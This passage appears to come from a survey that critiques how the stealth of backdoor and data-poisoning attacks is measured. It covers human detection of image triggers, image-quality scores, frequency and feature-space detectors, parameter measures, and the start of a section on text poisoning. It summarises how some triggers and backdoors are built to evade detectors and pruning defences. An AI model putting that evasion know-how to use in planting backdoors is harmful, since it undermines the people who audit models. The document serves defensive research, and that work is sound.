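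Image scores can mispredict what people notice. The Instagram filter had the worst average PSNR in the study, 12.6 dB. A square patch from an attack called TrojanNN scored 19.0 dB and had a slightly better LPIPS. But people who weren't shown the original image flagged the patch about 99 per cent of the time and the filter less than 40 per cent.

Within noise-based attacks, the correlations stay strong even when people did not see the original, at −0.75 for PSNR and 0.75 for LPIPS. These attacks all cover the image with a similar kind of pattern and differ mainly in its strength. The correlation is not strong for ℓ∞, probably because most of the adversarial attacks used the same limit of 8 levels per pixel value and so have similar ℓ∞ scores.

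In *Hide and Seek*, FSIM was almost unrelated to detection across all attacks, and BadNets' patch had an average FSIM of 0.960, higher than that of any noise-based attack. A high FSIM is therefore poor evidence that people would miss a trigger. This weakens some of the evidence for INACTIVE, whose FSIM of 0.969 was one of the scores that Zhang and colleagues had not directly optimised, although INACTIVE also did well with the five observers in their own study.

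Laidlaw and colleagues found a much closer match. Across seven kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, average LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This is a linear correlation, so it is not directly comparable with the rank correlations. The conditions favoured the score, because people saw both images, the attacks included no patches, and using each attack at three strengths created differences that any reasonable score should pick up.

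### Cut-offs for "imperceptible"

Even a perfect rank correlation between image scores and human judgements would show only which attacks are easier to see. Calling a trigger imperceptible based on its score also requires a cut-off, and little evidence from observers supports the cut-offs in recent papers.

Lin and colleagues describe triggers with a PSNR between 26 and 34 dB as visually imperceptible. The three noise-based backdoors in *Hide and Seek* averaged 27.4, 28.1 and 34.6 dB, and people usually noticed them. Lin and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet, where detail helps to hide noise, so their triggers may be harder to see than those results suggest, but PSNR alone cannot establish that. Even when an adversarial attack averaged 44.3 dB, people called 23.3 per cent of its image pairs different, compared with 5.2 per cent of identical pairs.

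The claimed cut-off for LPIPS is 0.5. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched backdoored models for other patterns that set off the same backdoor. They were not trying to make these patterns stealthy, but they report in an appendix that the LPIPS of the altered images stayed below 0.29, which they call well within the threshold of imperceptibility. In *Hide and Seek*, people usually noticed attacks such as Hidden Trigger and BadNets, whose average LPIPS was only 0.02 to 0.03.

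The sources cited for the 0.5 figure do not support this use. Abad and colleagues cite Ghazanfari and colleagues, who wrote that people can observe a difference when LPIPS is above 0.5. That does not mean people cannot observe one below 0.5. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues, whose main text uses 0.5 as a limit for their own attacks on CIFAR-10, not as the point where observers began to notice a change.

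The scale changed along the way as well. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖₂,

where φ(*x*) is the list of the network's normalised activations for image *x*. This version takes a square root and leaves out the weights fitted to human choices. The usual LPIPS keeps the squares and the weights. Squaring alone turns 0.5 into 0.25, and the weights change it further. On Tiny-ImageNet, Abad and colleagues' values were between 0.278 and 0.287, which would already be over the limit.

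The LPIPS values in the two studies should also be compared with care. Abad and colleagues used AlexNet on images of 32×32 and 64×64 pixels, while *Hide and Seek* averages over six datasets and does not name its network. The values for WaNet are fairly close, at 0.007 on CIFAR-10 in the first study and 0.003 on average in the second. The values for noise differ much more. With changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, Abad and colleagues report an LPIPS of about 0.127 and an SSIM of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Under the same limit, the noise-based attacks in *Hide and Seek* had an LPIPS of 0.011 or less and an SSIM of at least 0.93.

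An SSIM of 0.25 is hard to explain with changes that small, and neither score changed much when Abad and colleagues raised the limit to 32 levels. Perhaps the two images in each pair had different pixel scales. The limits are a safer basis for comparison than the scores. *Hide and Seek* concludes that a limit of 8 levels is already too high for changes across the whole image to go unnoticed, and Abad and colleagues used limits of 8, 16 and 32.

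When the observers could see the original image alongside, they detected 17 attacks more than 70 per cent of the time, and 11 of those more than 85 per cent of the time. These results are evidence against Wu and colleagues' conclusion that most backdoor attacks are stealthy, which they inferred from small differences in image quality without an explicit cut-off.

### A score learned from human ratings

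If existing scores match human judgement poorly, researchers can train a model to predict that judgement directly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues did this for adversarial images in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*. They applied 12 attacks, most at several strengths, to 400 clean photographs and kept the 10,586 altered images that fooled a classifier. Sixty observers took part, and 15 of them rated each image.

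The observers always saw the clean photograph on the left and the altered one on the right, and had five seconds to decide whether they could easily see a difference. If they could, they gave a score from 0 to just under 80, depending on how annoying it was. If not, they opened a map of the differences, magnified it from 5 up to 20 times, and gave a score from 80 to 100, depending on the magnification at which the change became visible. Scores from 80 to 100 therefore measure the size of changes that people could not easily see in the photograph itself.

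Liu and colleagues then averaged the ratings, after removing any more than 1.96*s*/√15 from the average as outliers, where *s* is the standard deviation of the 15 ratings. That is only about half a standard deviation, so the rule removes about 60 per cent of the ratings if they follow a bell curve. The average may hardly change, but the rule also discards the ratings of observers who see much more than the rest, and they are the most likely to notice an attack.

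The model, A2SM, takes the clean and the altered image and extracts features from both with two neural networks, one suited to fine detail and the other to the picture as a whole. It compares the features and predicts a score *s*ᵢ for each region *i*, along with a weight *a*ᵢ for how much the region matters. The final score is the weighted average:

score = Σ *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ.

The weights make a strong change in an important part of the picture count for more than the same change in a corner. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its score and the average human rating. Liu and colleagues used 60 per cent of the photographs for training, 20 per cent for tuning and 20 per cent for the final test.

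| Score | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.748 | 0.827 |
| PSNR | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| AHIQ, not retrained | 0.453 | 0.457 |
| AHIQ, retrained on these images | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| A2SM | 0.984 | 0.978 |

A2SM clearly beats PSNR and SSIM, but most of the gain comes from the training data. AHIQ, an earlier model for rating image quality, did far worse than PSNR at first, but it almost matched A2SM after Liu and colleagues retrained it on their images.

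This makes it doubtful that A2SM would work on poisoned images, which Liu and colleagues did not test. They did test it on kinds of distortion it had not been trained on. When they trained it on adversarial images, its rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 across four standard image-quality datasets. It beat PSNR on all four, but by 0.06 or less on three of them. When they trained it on ordinary distortions such as blur and tested it on adversarial images, its correlation was 0.875, just below PSNR's.

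The adversarial images include some noise, square blocks and warps that resemble backdoor triggers, but no cartoon overlays or Instagram filters. A reliable score for poisoned images would require ratings of poisoned images. Even then, a model trained on side-by-side ratings would predict what the owner of the original data notices, which can be very different from what everyone else notices, as the Instagram filter shows.

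Attackers can also fool A2SM. Liu and colleagues added a second, barely visible pattern to images that already contained adversarial noise, and the predicted score rose by an average of 0.09 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore recommend using A2SM to judge finished attacks but advise against using it to design new ones.

### Newer attacks

*Hide and Seek* covers only attacks from 2021 or earlier, not later ones such as BppAttack and Narcissus. Some newer triggers are probably much harder to see. For example, the observers recruited by Xiang and colleagues did no better than guessing.

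A more recent comparison shows that newer methods do not always produce less visible changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that make adversarial images by changing colours or using diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. These attacks do not limit the size of pixel changes and instead try to keep the picture natural. One of the six, which shifts an image's hue and saturation, was also in *Hide and Seek*.

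The 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw a random selection, so the real and altered versions of a picture did not necessarily appear together. Fazlija and colleagues recruited through Prolific, another website for paid studies. Of the 128 people they invited to the first experiment, 17 failed a colour vision test, 16 failed a test of whether they understood the task, and 5 failed checks hidden among the images. After all exclusions, 74 sets of answers remained.

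An attack counted as imperceptible only if two statistical tests ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between the average rating of its images and that of real images. Fazlija and colleagues based this margin on how much the ratings of real images varied between simulated groups of participants.

None of the six attacks produced imperceptible images. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also consistently flagged the altered images from four of them. The attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist small changes, which forced them to alter the images more. The test also involved no poisoned data, so it did not measure how visible current backdoor triggers are.

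The detection rates for noise are the results in *Hide and Seek* most likely to be out of date, because newer attacks have found faint patterns that models learn more easily. The high rates for patches should last longer, since a patch big enough to work in the real world is also big enough to see. The effects of plain backgrounds and of not having the original image should also last, because they depend on human vision and on what the observer can compare, whatever the trigger is.

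## Measurements of frequency content and of the model's internals

Software may easily detect a trigger that people overlook. It can analyse an image's frequency content or measure how a trained model responds to the image.

### Frequency analysis

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image of *N*×*N* pixels with values *g*(*x*, *y*), the strength of each pattern is

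*D*(*j*, *k*) = *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ Σₓ Σᵧ *g*(*x*, *y*) cos[π(*x* + ½)*j*/*N*] cos[π(*y* + ½)*k*/*N*],

where *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are scaling constants. Low values of *j* and *k* stand for gradual changes across the picture, and high values for changes from one pixel to the next.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly similar, so low frequencies dominate. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites the classic finding that a component's strength falls roughly with the square of its frequency. A component with ten times the frequency is about a hundredth as strong, so even faint noise can stand out at high frequencies, where the photograph contains very little.

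All eight kinds of trigger the researchers examined left strong traces at high frequencies. A patch has sharp edges, and an overlay such as Blend's mixes two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. Faint noise consists largely of high frequencies.

They then trained a detector without showing it any of the triggers. Half of its training images were clean, and the other half carried random blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays of other pictures. A second detector used the pixels instead of the DCT. The table gives the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each detector caught.

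| Trigger | Frequency detector | Pixel detector |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90.5 | 1.4 |
| Blend overlay | 96.3 | 30.9 |
| Faint noise (limited ℓ₂) | 99.99 | 56.5 |
| A few altered pixels (limited ℓ₀) | 100 | 0 |

The frequency detector averaged 98.5 per cent over all triggers and three datasets. The published accuracies imply that both detectors wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images, so false alarms do not explain the frequency detector's lead. On German road signs, however, its false alarm rate was about 12 per cent. Its sensitivity (d′) to Blend's overlay on these signs was about 3.7, hardly better than the 3.5 of the human observers in the WaNet test. The detector's main advantages are its speed and its performance on faint noise. The researchers did not test it on WaNet's warp.

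The detector also needs training on clean images similar to those it will inspect. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to road signs, it still caught nearly all the triggers but flagged about 63 per cent of the clean signs. In a set of 9,900 clean signs and 100 poisoned ones, it would raise more than 6,000 false alarms. Retuning it with 100 clean signs reduced the false alarm rate to about 17 per cent, but also reduced its detection rate for Blend from 96 to 46 per cent.

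### Triggers designed to pass frequency analysis

The same researchers designed a smooth trigger with no visible trace at high frequencies. It had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.25 per cent on CIFAR-10, with one-tenth of the training data poisoned. Retuning the detector on other smoothed patterns did not help it find this trigger. After retuning on the smooth trigger itself, the detector correctly classified 82.49 per cent of images with and without that trigger. It also detected an average of 89.37 per cent of images with other smoothed patterns it had not seen. A frequency detector can therefore adapt to new triggers, but only if its training includes something similar.

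Later attacks aim to pass both kinds of inspection. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes the earlier smooth triggers as visible, and its attack alters frequencies to which the model is sensitive. It also proposes two defences that change an input's frequency content to weaken such triggers. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) keeps the change at each chosen frequency small, on the grounds that people find such changes hard to perceive. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) treats limits on both frequency content and visible change as part of an attack's stealth requirements.

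*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) penalises the ℓ₂ distance between the frequency content of the clean and the poisoned image. With suitable scaling, the DCT preserves ℓ₂ distance, so the penalty limits the total size of the change, which PSNR also measures. Whether a detector detects the change also depends on which frequencies it affects, which the ℓ₂ distance does not measure.

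### Separation in feature space

A model's internals can also reveal differences between clean and poisoned images. An image classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called activations or features, before the classifier chooses a label. The list has 512 numbers in the ResNet18 networks that Tajalli and colleagues used. Images that the model treats alike have similar lists, so poisoned images may form a separate group even if they look the same as clean ones.

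The silhouette score measures how separate two groups are. For each image, let *a* be its average distance to the other images in its own group and *b* its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the overall score is the average over all images. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, for example, *s* is 0.6. A score near 1 means that the clean and poisoned images form distinct groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

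Tajalli and colleagues compute the score after reducing the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting complex data. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the plot can exaggerate or hide a gap between groups. The score also treats all the poisoned images as one group. WaNet's poisoned images split into several clusters according to what they actually show, which lowers the score even if each cluster is distinct.

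The researchers therefore added a measure that compares each original class separately with the clean images of the target class:

CDBI = average over classes *p* of (*S*ₜ + *S*ₚ) / *M*ₜₚ.

*S*ₜ and *S*ₚ are the average distances of the images from the centres of their own groups, and *M*ₜₚ is the distance between the two centres. A higher value means more overlap. When attacks were ranked by this measure on the t-SNE map and on the original features, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.84 depending on the dataset, so the measure is useful only for comparing attacks measured in the same way.

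### Concentration in parameter space

A backdoor may also rely on a small number of channels, the parts of a network's layers that respond to particular patterns. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, looked for such channels with a measure called trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel *k*, it is

TACₖ = (1/|*D*|) Σ ‖*f*ₖ(*x*) − *f*ₖ(*T*(*x*))‖₂,

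where the sum runs over a set *D* of clean images, *f*ₖ is the channel's output and *T* adds the trigger. A high TAC means that the trigger strongly changes the channel's output.

They also designed Grond, an attack that keeps the correct labels, uses a faint trigger and spreads the backdoor over many channels. The table gives some of Tajalli and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The TAC shown is the highest value in the last convolutional layer. The poisoning rate was 5 per cent, except for Adap-Patch, whose backdoor mostly failed at that rate.

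| Attack | ASR (%) | Silhouette score | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 0.507 | 3.90 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 0.500 | 8.50 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 0.382 | 10.7 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 0.435 | 2.43 |
| Adap-Patch, 0.3% poisoned | 92.2 | 0.050 | 3.94 |
| DFBA | 100 | undefined | 413 |

By most image scores, BppAttack's trigger is far fainter than BadNets' patch, but the model separates poisoned images from clean ones almost equally well for both attacks. WaNet's warp changes the most responsive channel more than twice as much as BadNets' patch does. DFBA's TAC is extreme because the attack puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer. DFBA has no silhouette score because it poisons no training images.

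The poisoning rate can matter as much as the choice of attack. Narcissus had a silhouette score of 0.491 at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent and −0.007 at 0.3 per cent, although its ASR was about 99 per cent or more at both rates. Narcissus alters only correctly labelled images of the target class, so a rate of 5 per cent poisons half of that class.

TAC can be high even in a clean model, because a large change to an image alters that model's channels too. Tajalli and colleagues therefore divide each channel's TAC by its value in a clean model. They then multiply the result by an upper bound, calculated from the weights, on how strongly the channel can amplify changes in its input. Averaged over the last convolutional layer, this combined measure is 16.2 for BadNets and 10.2 for DFBA. A single extreme channel has little effect on an average over hundreds, so two measures of the same model's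 channels can rank attacks in opposite orders.

### Ten attacks in three spaces

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether such measures are interchangeable. They trained nine attacks at two poisoning rates on each of four datasets and added one DFBA configuration per dataset, for a total of 76 configurations. They applied ten measures to the images, three to the features and three to the parameters, and oriented all the scales so that a higher number meant a larger footprint. They then calculated how closely each pair of measures agreed on the ranking.

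The table shows the average rank correlations. The last column pools the datasets and gives 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measures compared | Within each dataset | Pooled (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 | +0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) |
| Image with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) |
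| Image with parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |

A good image score thus gives almost no information about separation in the model's features. The negative correlation with the parameter measures suggests that fainter triggers need more concentrated backdoors, but its interval includes zero. The intervals are wide because the researchers resampled whole attacks instead of single configurations. This is the right choice, since eight models with the same trigger are not independent.

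There is stronger evidence that measures agree more within a space than across spaces. The gap between the average correlations is 0.50, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Part of this gap is automatic because several measures are calculated from others. Removing three such measures reduces the gap to 0.35, but its interval still excludes zero.

The researchers also averaged each attack's position among all configurations on the same dataset, on a scale from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest).

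| Attack | Images | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST (style filter) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

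BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the images, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. A large footprint in one space doesn't guarantee a small one in another, as DFST shows. The numbers are relative to this group of attacks, so a value of 0.15 for BppAttack doesn't mean that a detector would miss its trigger.

Grond is the most balanced attack, but two of its designers, Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek, also worked on the comparison. The parameter measures favor Grond too, because its training reduces the same upper bound on amplification that the comparison uses. On CIFAR-10 this bound was 3.60 for Grond and 6.09 for a clean model. In the comparison, a lower value counts as a smaller footprint, but an auditor who knows the usual values for clean models might find Grond's low value suspicious. On Tiny-ImageNet the two values were nearly equal (4.33 and 4.19), so this check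 would not always work.

### Excluding failed attacks

An attack that fails to plant a backdoor usually leaves little to measure, so it can appear very stealthy. On Imagenette, BppAttack's TAC was 59.2 at the higher poisoning rate but only 0.39 at the lower one, because the attack did not plant a backdoor at the lower rate.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the rankings with a minimum ASR. A minimum of 60 per cent removed 15 of the 76 configurations, and a minimum of 80 per cent removed 25. The same three attacks had the smallest footprints, but Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one configuration left at the 80 per cent minimum.

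The researchers retrained each of those two configurations 14 times, with different random seeds and target classes. Adap-Patch's silhouette score ranged from 0.02 to 0.20 over all 15 runs, while the lowest score among 28 models with other attacks was 0.37. Grond also stayed low on two of the parameter measures, but its TAC values overlapped with those of the other models. The low values were therefore not the result of a lucky training run. However, the 28 models covered only BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, so the retraining does not test Adap-Patch against Narcissus, whose silhouette score was even lower at the same poisoning rate.

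The trade-off between stealth and success is also sharper in some spaces than in others. BppAttack and DFBA make only small changes to the image and reach an ASR close to 100 per cent. The smallest change in the features, from Adap-Patch on Tiny-ImageNet, came with an ASR of only 41.6 per cent.

The researchers recommend that papers specify whether a claim of stealth refers to images, features or parameters, and that they support a claim of general stealth with at least one measure from each of these spaces. They suggest a pixel score and a perceptual score for the images. They want a measure of overall separation for the features, plus one that compares classes separately if the poisoned images may form several clusters. For the parameters, a paper should report both how strongly channels respond to the trigger and how much those channels influence the output. Papers should also state what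 the attacker controls. The researchers warn against reading their results as a ranking, because five of the attacks they compared only poisoned data, four controlled the training and DFBA edited a finished model.

### An information-based score

Another way to study the internals is to follow them during training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another:

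*I*(*X*; *Z*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *z*) log [*p*(*x*, *z*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*z*))].

It is 0 when the two are independent. The researchers estimate how much the last hidden layer *Z* retains about the image *X*, and how much it reveals about the model's prediction *Y*′. They do this at several points in training for the clean images of the target class, for its poisoned images and for both together. The stealth score is the average difference from the other classes:

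score = (1 / (2|*E*||*K*|)) Σₑ Σₖ (Δ*I*(*X*; *Z*) + Δ*I*(*Z*; *Y*′)),

where *E* is the set of points in training and *K* the three groups of images. A low score means that the target class develops much like the others.

With 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BadNets had the best score of six attacks, 0.28. FTrojan, which hides its trigger in an image's frequency content, had the worst, 0.55, although its PSNR was above 40 dB and its SSIM rounded to 1.00. Liu and colleagues conclude that BadNets' visible patch is better integrated into the model than FTrojan's nearly invisible trigger.

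Most of the difference comes from the prediction part of the score, which was 0.17 for BadNets and 0.68 for FTrojan. On the image part, the two were close (0.39 and 0.42), and WaNet did better than both. "Integrated" is a questionable description of BadNets, because the researchers' own t-SNE maps show its poisoned images in a distinct cluster. Tajalli and colleagues also found them well separated from clean images. BadNets can therefore look stealthy or conspicuous inside the model, depending on the measure.

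The ranking also depends on the dataset and the poisoning rate. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack did better than BadNets (0.49 against 0.53). It was also slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at lower poisoning rates (0.46 against 0.48). These comparisons are not quite fair, because the label-consistent attack's poisoning rates apply only to the target class. The main experiment poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 images, far more than a cautious attacker would risk.

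The results table gives one value for each setting, with no margin of error and no score for a clean model. Classes differ even without poisoning, so it is unclear how much of a score of 0.28 comes from the backdoor. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Tajalli and colleagues tested people, so their contrast between what is visible and what can be found in the model relies on image scores in place of human judgement.

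### Measures that need the trigger

A real defender could not calculate most of these numbers. TAC requires the trigger, which Xu, Liu and colleagues say makes it unsuitable as a practical defence. The silhouette score requires knowing which training images are poisoned, and a defender who knew that could delete them. Of the 16 measures in the three-space study, only the upper bound on amplification can be calculated from the model's weights alone.

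An auditor can often learn little from that one measure. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.09 for the clean model, 6.33 for WaNet and 6.59 for BadNets. These differences are too small to tell the models apart, because retraining the same attack with another random seed typically changed the measure by about 17 per cent.

A large footprint therefore shows that evidence of the backdoor exists, but a defender might not find it. A small footprint is somewhat more informative, because a defender without the trigger would probably find even less with the same measure. But another measure might still reveal the backdoor, particularly if the first discards information, as a two-dimensional map of 512 features does.

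Some defences rely on guesses about the trigger because the defender does not know it. The frequency detector was trained on artificial triggers, and Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that could be the trigger. These methods test what a defender can do, but only against triggers similar to the guesses.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Other defences try to remove any backdoor without first searching for one. Pruning disables suspicious channels, and fine-tuning continues training on a small set of clean images. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including four based on pruning and five on fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, at least one of these nine brought the ASR of every attack below 60 per cent, their threshold for a failed attack.

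The table shows the ASR in per cent before and after two of the defences. CLP prunes channels that could amplify changes too strongly, and it uses no data. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights.

| Attack | No defence | CLP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 49.0 | 2.8 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| BppAttack | 99.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 97.8 | 24.0 |
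| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 99.6 | 22.4 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 87.9 | 80.1 |

FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all 12 attacks to 24 per cent or less. CLP, a pruning method, worked better against the faint triggers of WaNet and BppAttack than against BadNets' obvious patch. This fits the suggestion that fainter triggers need more concentrated backdoors, but the comparison covers only three attacks, and CLP also cut the ASR of Blend's more visible overlay to 0.5 per cent. CLP's success against WaNet also shows that weights can contain usable evidence of a backdoor even when their most extreme value looks normal, as it did in the three-space study.

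The result did not hold on every dataset. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers tested only three of the nine defences, and the AdvDoor attack kept an ASR above 60 per cent against all three (98.9 per cent after FT-SAM). Grond remained effective against every pruning and fine-tuning defence in the study, but it was designed with such defences in mind.

These experiments measure how easily a defender can remove a backdoor, not whether the defender would notice it. A company that fine-tunes every model it receives may remove a backdoor without learning that it was there. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe such an attack as lacking stealth in parameter space, even though it went unnoticed, which blurs the distinction between detecting a backdoor and removing it.

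### Evading a list of detectors

Papers often argue that an attack is stealthy because several known detectors miss it. But each detector looks for a particular kind of evidence. Neural Cleanse in its original form looks for small patches, so it may miss an attack that warps the whole image, even if that attack is not hard to find by other means.

Tajalli and colleagues compared their measurements with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. After they allowed for differences between datasets and in attack success, a measure was most strongly linked to a defence's results when both concerned the same space. No measure predicted the outcome of every defence. Evading ten detectors that all examine features is therefore weaker evidence of stealth than the number of detectors suggests.

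A detector may also miss an attack only because its scores are read in the wrong direction. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. When Zeng and colleagues tested a detector called Meta Neural Analysis on models with their smooth trigger, its AUC was 0.078. The detector nearly always gave the clean model the higher score, so the scores still contained strong evidence of the trigger, and reversing them would have given an AUC of 0.92. After the researchers included smooth triggers in the detector's training, the AUC rose to 0.694.

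Detectors also improve. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, modified Neural Cleanse to look for patterns that fool the suspect model but not a repaired copy of it. With patch triggers, the new version beat the original at every poisoning rate they tried. It also reached an AUC of 1.00 on ImageNet for models poisoned with ReFool's fake reflections, although it searches for one fixed pattern and reflections vary from image to image. A paper published before such an improvement could have correctly reported that its attack evaded Neural Cleanse.

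### Harder to detect or harder to remove

An attacker wants a backdoor that goes undetected and survives attempts to remove it. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that these aims conflict for attackers who can only poison data. Adding more poisoned images makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

The researchers define detection as a game. The defender trains one model on clean data and another on partly poisoned data. The detector receives one of the two, chosen by coin toss, and a small set of trusted images, and must determine whether the model has a backdoor. They measure the detector's success by AUC.

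| BadNets on | Poisoned images | ASR (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93 | 0.96 |

With five poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 backdoor usually worked and the detector did little better than guessing. To measure how hard the backdoors were to remove, Lukas and Kerschbaum fine-tuned the models on clean images equal to 1 per cent of the training data. Removal lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point for a backdoor planted with 10 images and by nearly two for one planted with 2,000.

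They found no data poisoning attack that was both undetectable and hard to remove. On ImageNet, for example, an attack based on Turner and colleagues' method had an AUC of only 0.55, but the repair reduced its ASR from 46 to 7 per cent. Splitting a trigger into parts that reinforce one another in use made a backdoor harder to remove, but the backdoor was still easy to detect.

The conflict is weaker than these extremes suggest. On CIFAR-10, detection hardly improved once the attack worked nearly every time, so an attacker could add more images beyond that point with little extra risk of being caught by this detector. The accuracy lost through removal also differed by only about one point. On ImageNet, the researchers trained three models for each setting, too few for a precise AUC.

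Poisoning fewer images doesn't make an attack stealthier on every measure. In Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, lowering BadNets' poisoning rate from 5 to 0.3 per cent reduced its silhouette score from 0.507 to 0.355 but doubled its TAC from 3.90 to 8.03. A defender who examines channels might therefore find the smaller attack easier to detect.

An attacker who controls the training can avoid much of the trade-off between surviving repair and evading detection. Lukas and Kerschbaum did this by confining the backdoor to a small random selection of the model's weights. The attack kept an ASR of at least 75 per cent after repair, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66.

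## Text and language models

Researchers who poison text measure how fluent and grammatical it is, whether it keeps the original meaning, whether it fits its label, and how often people detect it. They can't compare pixels as they would with images, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether a reader will notice it, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting every word can preserve it.

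### Fluency, meaning, label and suspicion

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of *N* words is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. Perplexity, like PSNR, is an average, so a strange word affects it less in a long text, just as a patch affects PSNR less in a large image. Replacing a word of probability 1/20 with one of probability 1/100,000 raises the perplexity of a 20-word sentence by about 53 per cent, but that of a 500-word document by less than 2 per cent, if nothing else changes. Counting grammar errors is simpler, but plenty of ordinary online text contains them too.

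Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, combined several measures. Their attack adds or replaces ordinary words in correctly labelled sentences, so that words such as "perhaps" become signs of the target label. They compared it with two earlier attacks on film reviews: Style, which rewrites sentences in the manner of the Bible, and Syntactic, which forces them into one unusual structure. They used four measures:

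- **Naturalness** is the share of poisoned sentences that a grammar classifier accepts.
- **Similarity** is the average rating by three crowd workers, who compared 30 poisoned sentences with the originals on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 3 (same meaning).
- **Consistency** is the share of 60 poisoned sentences that still fit the original label.
- **Suspicion** measures how well five crowd workers, voting on each sentence, picked out 50 poisoned sentences from a set of 200.

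| Attack | Naturalness | Similarity | Consistency | Suspicion (lower is stealthier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.79 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Syntactic | 0.39 | 1.84 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| BITE | 0.60 | 2.21 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

A sentence can do well on one measure and badly on another. The Syntactic attack turned the review "A trashy, exploitative, thoroughly unpleasant experience" into "When he found it, it was unpleasant". The new sentence is grammatical and still negative, but it has lost most of the original meaning. The Style attack turned the same review into "A trite, an exploiter, an utterly detestable experience". This keeps the tone but is poor English, even though Style had the best average naturalness.

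Measuring how similar a poisoned text is to the original requires having the original, as it does for images, and most readers of a dataset don't have it. BITE discards any single edit that lowers an automatic similarity score too far. But the edits add up, and people rated the edited texts only a little above "somewhat related" to the originals.

The suspicion score is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding poisoned and clean sentences. With a quarter of the sentences poisoned, random flagging scores at most about 0.50, so Style's 0.57 is close to chance. The gap between Style and BITE is about as large as the standard error of either score, and their consistency scores differ by one sentence out of 60.

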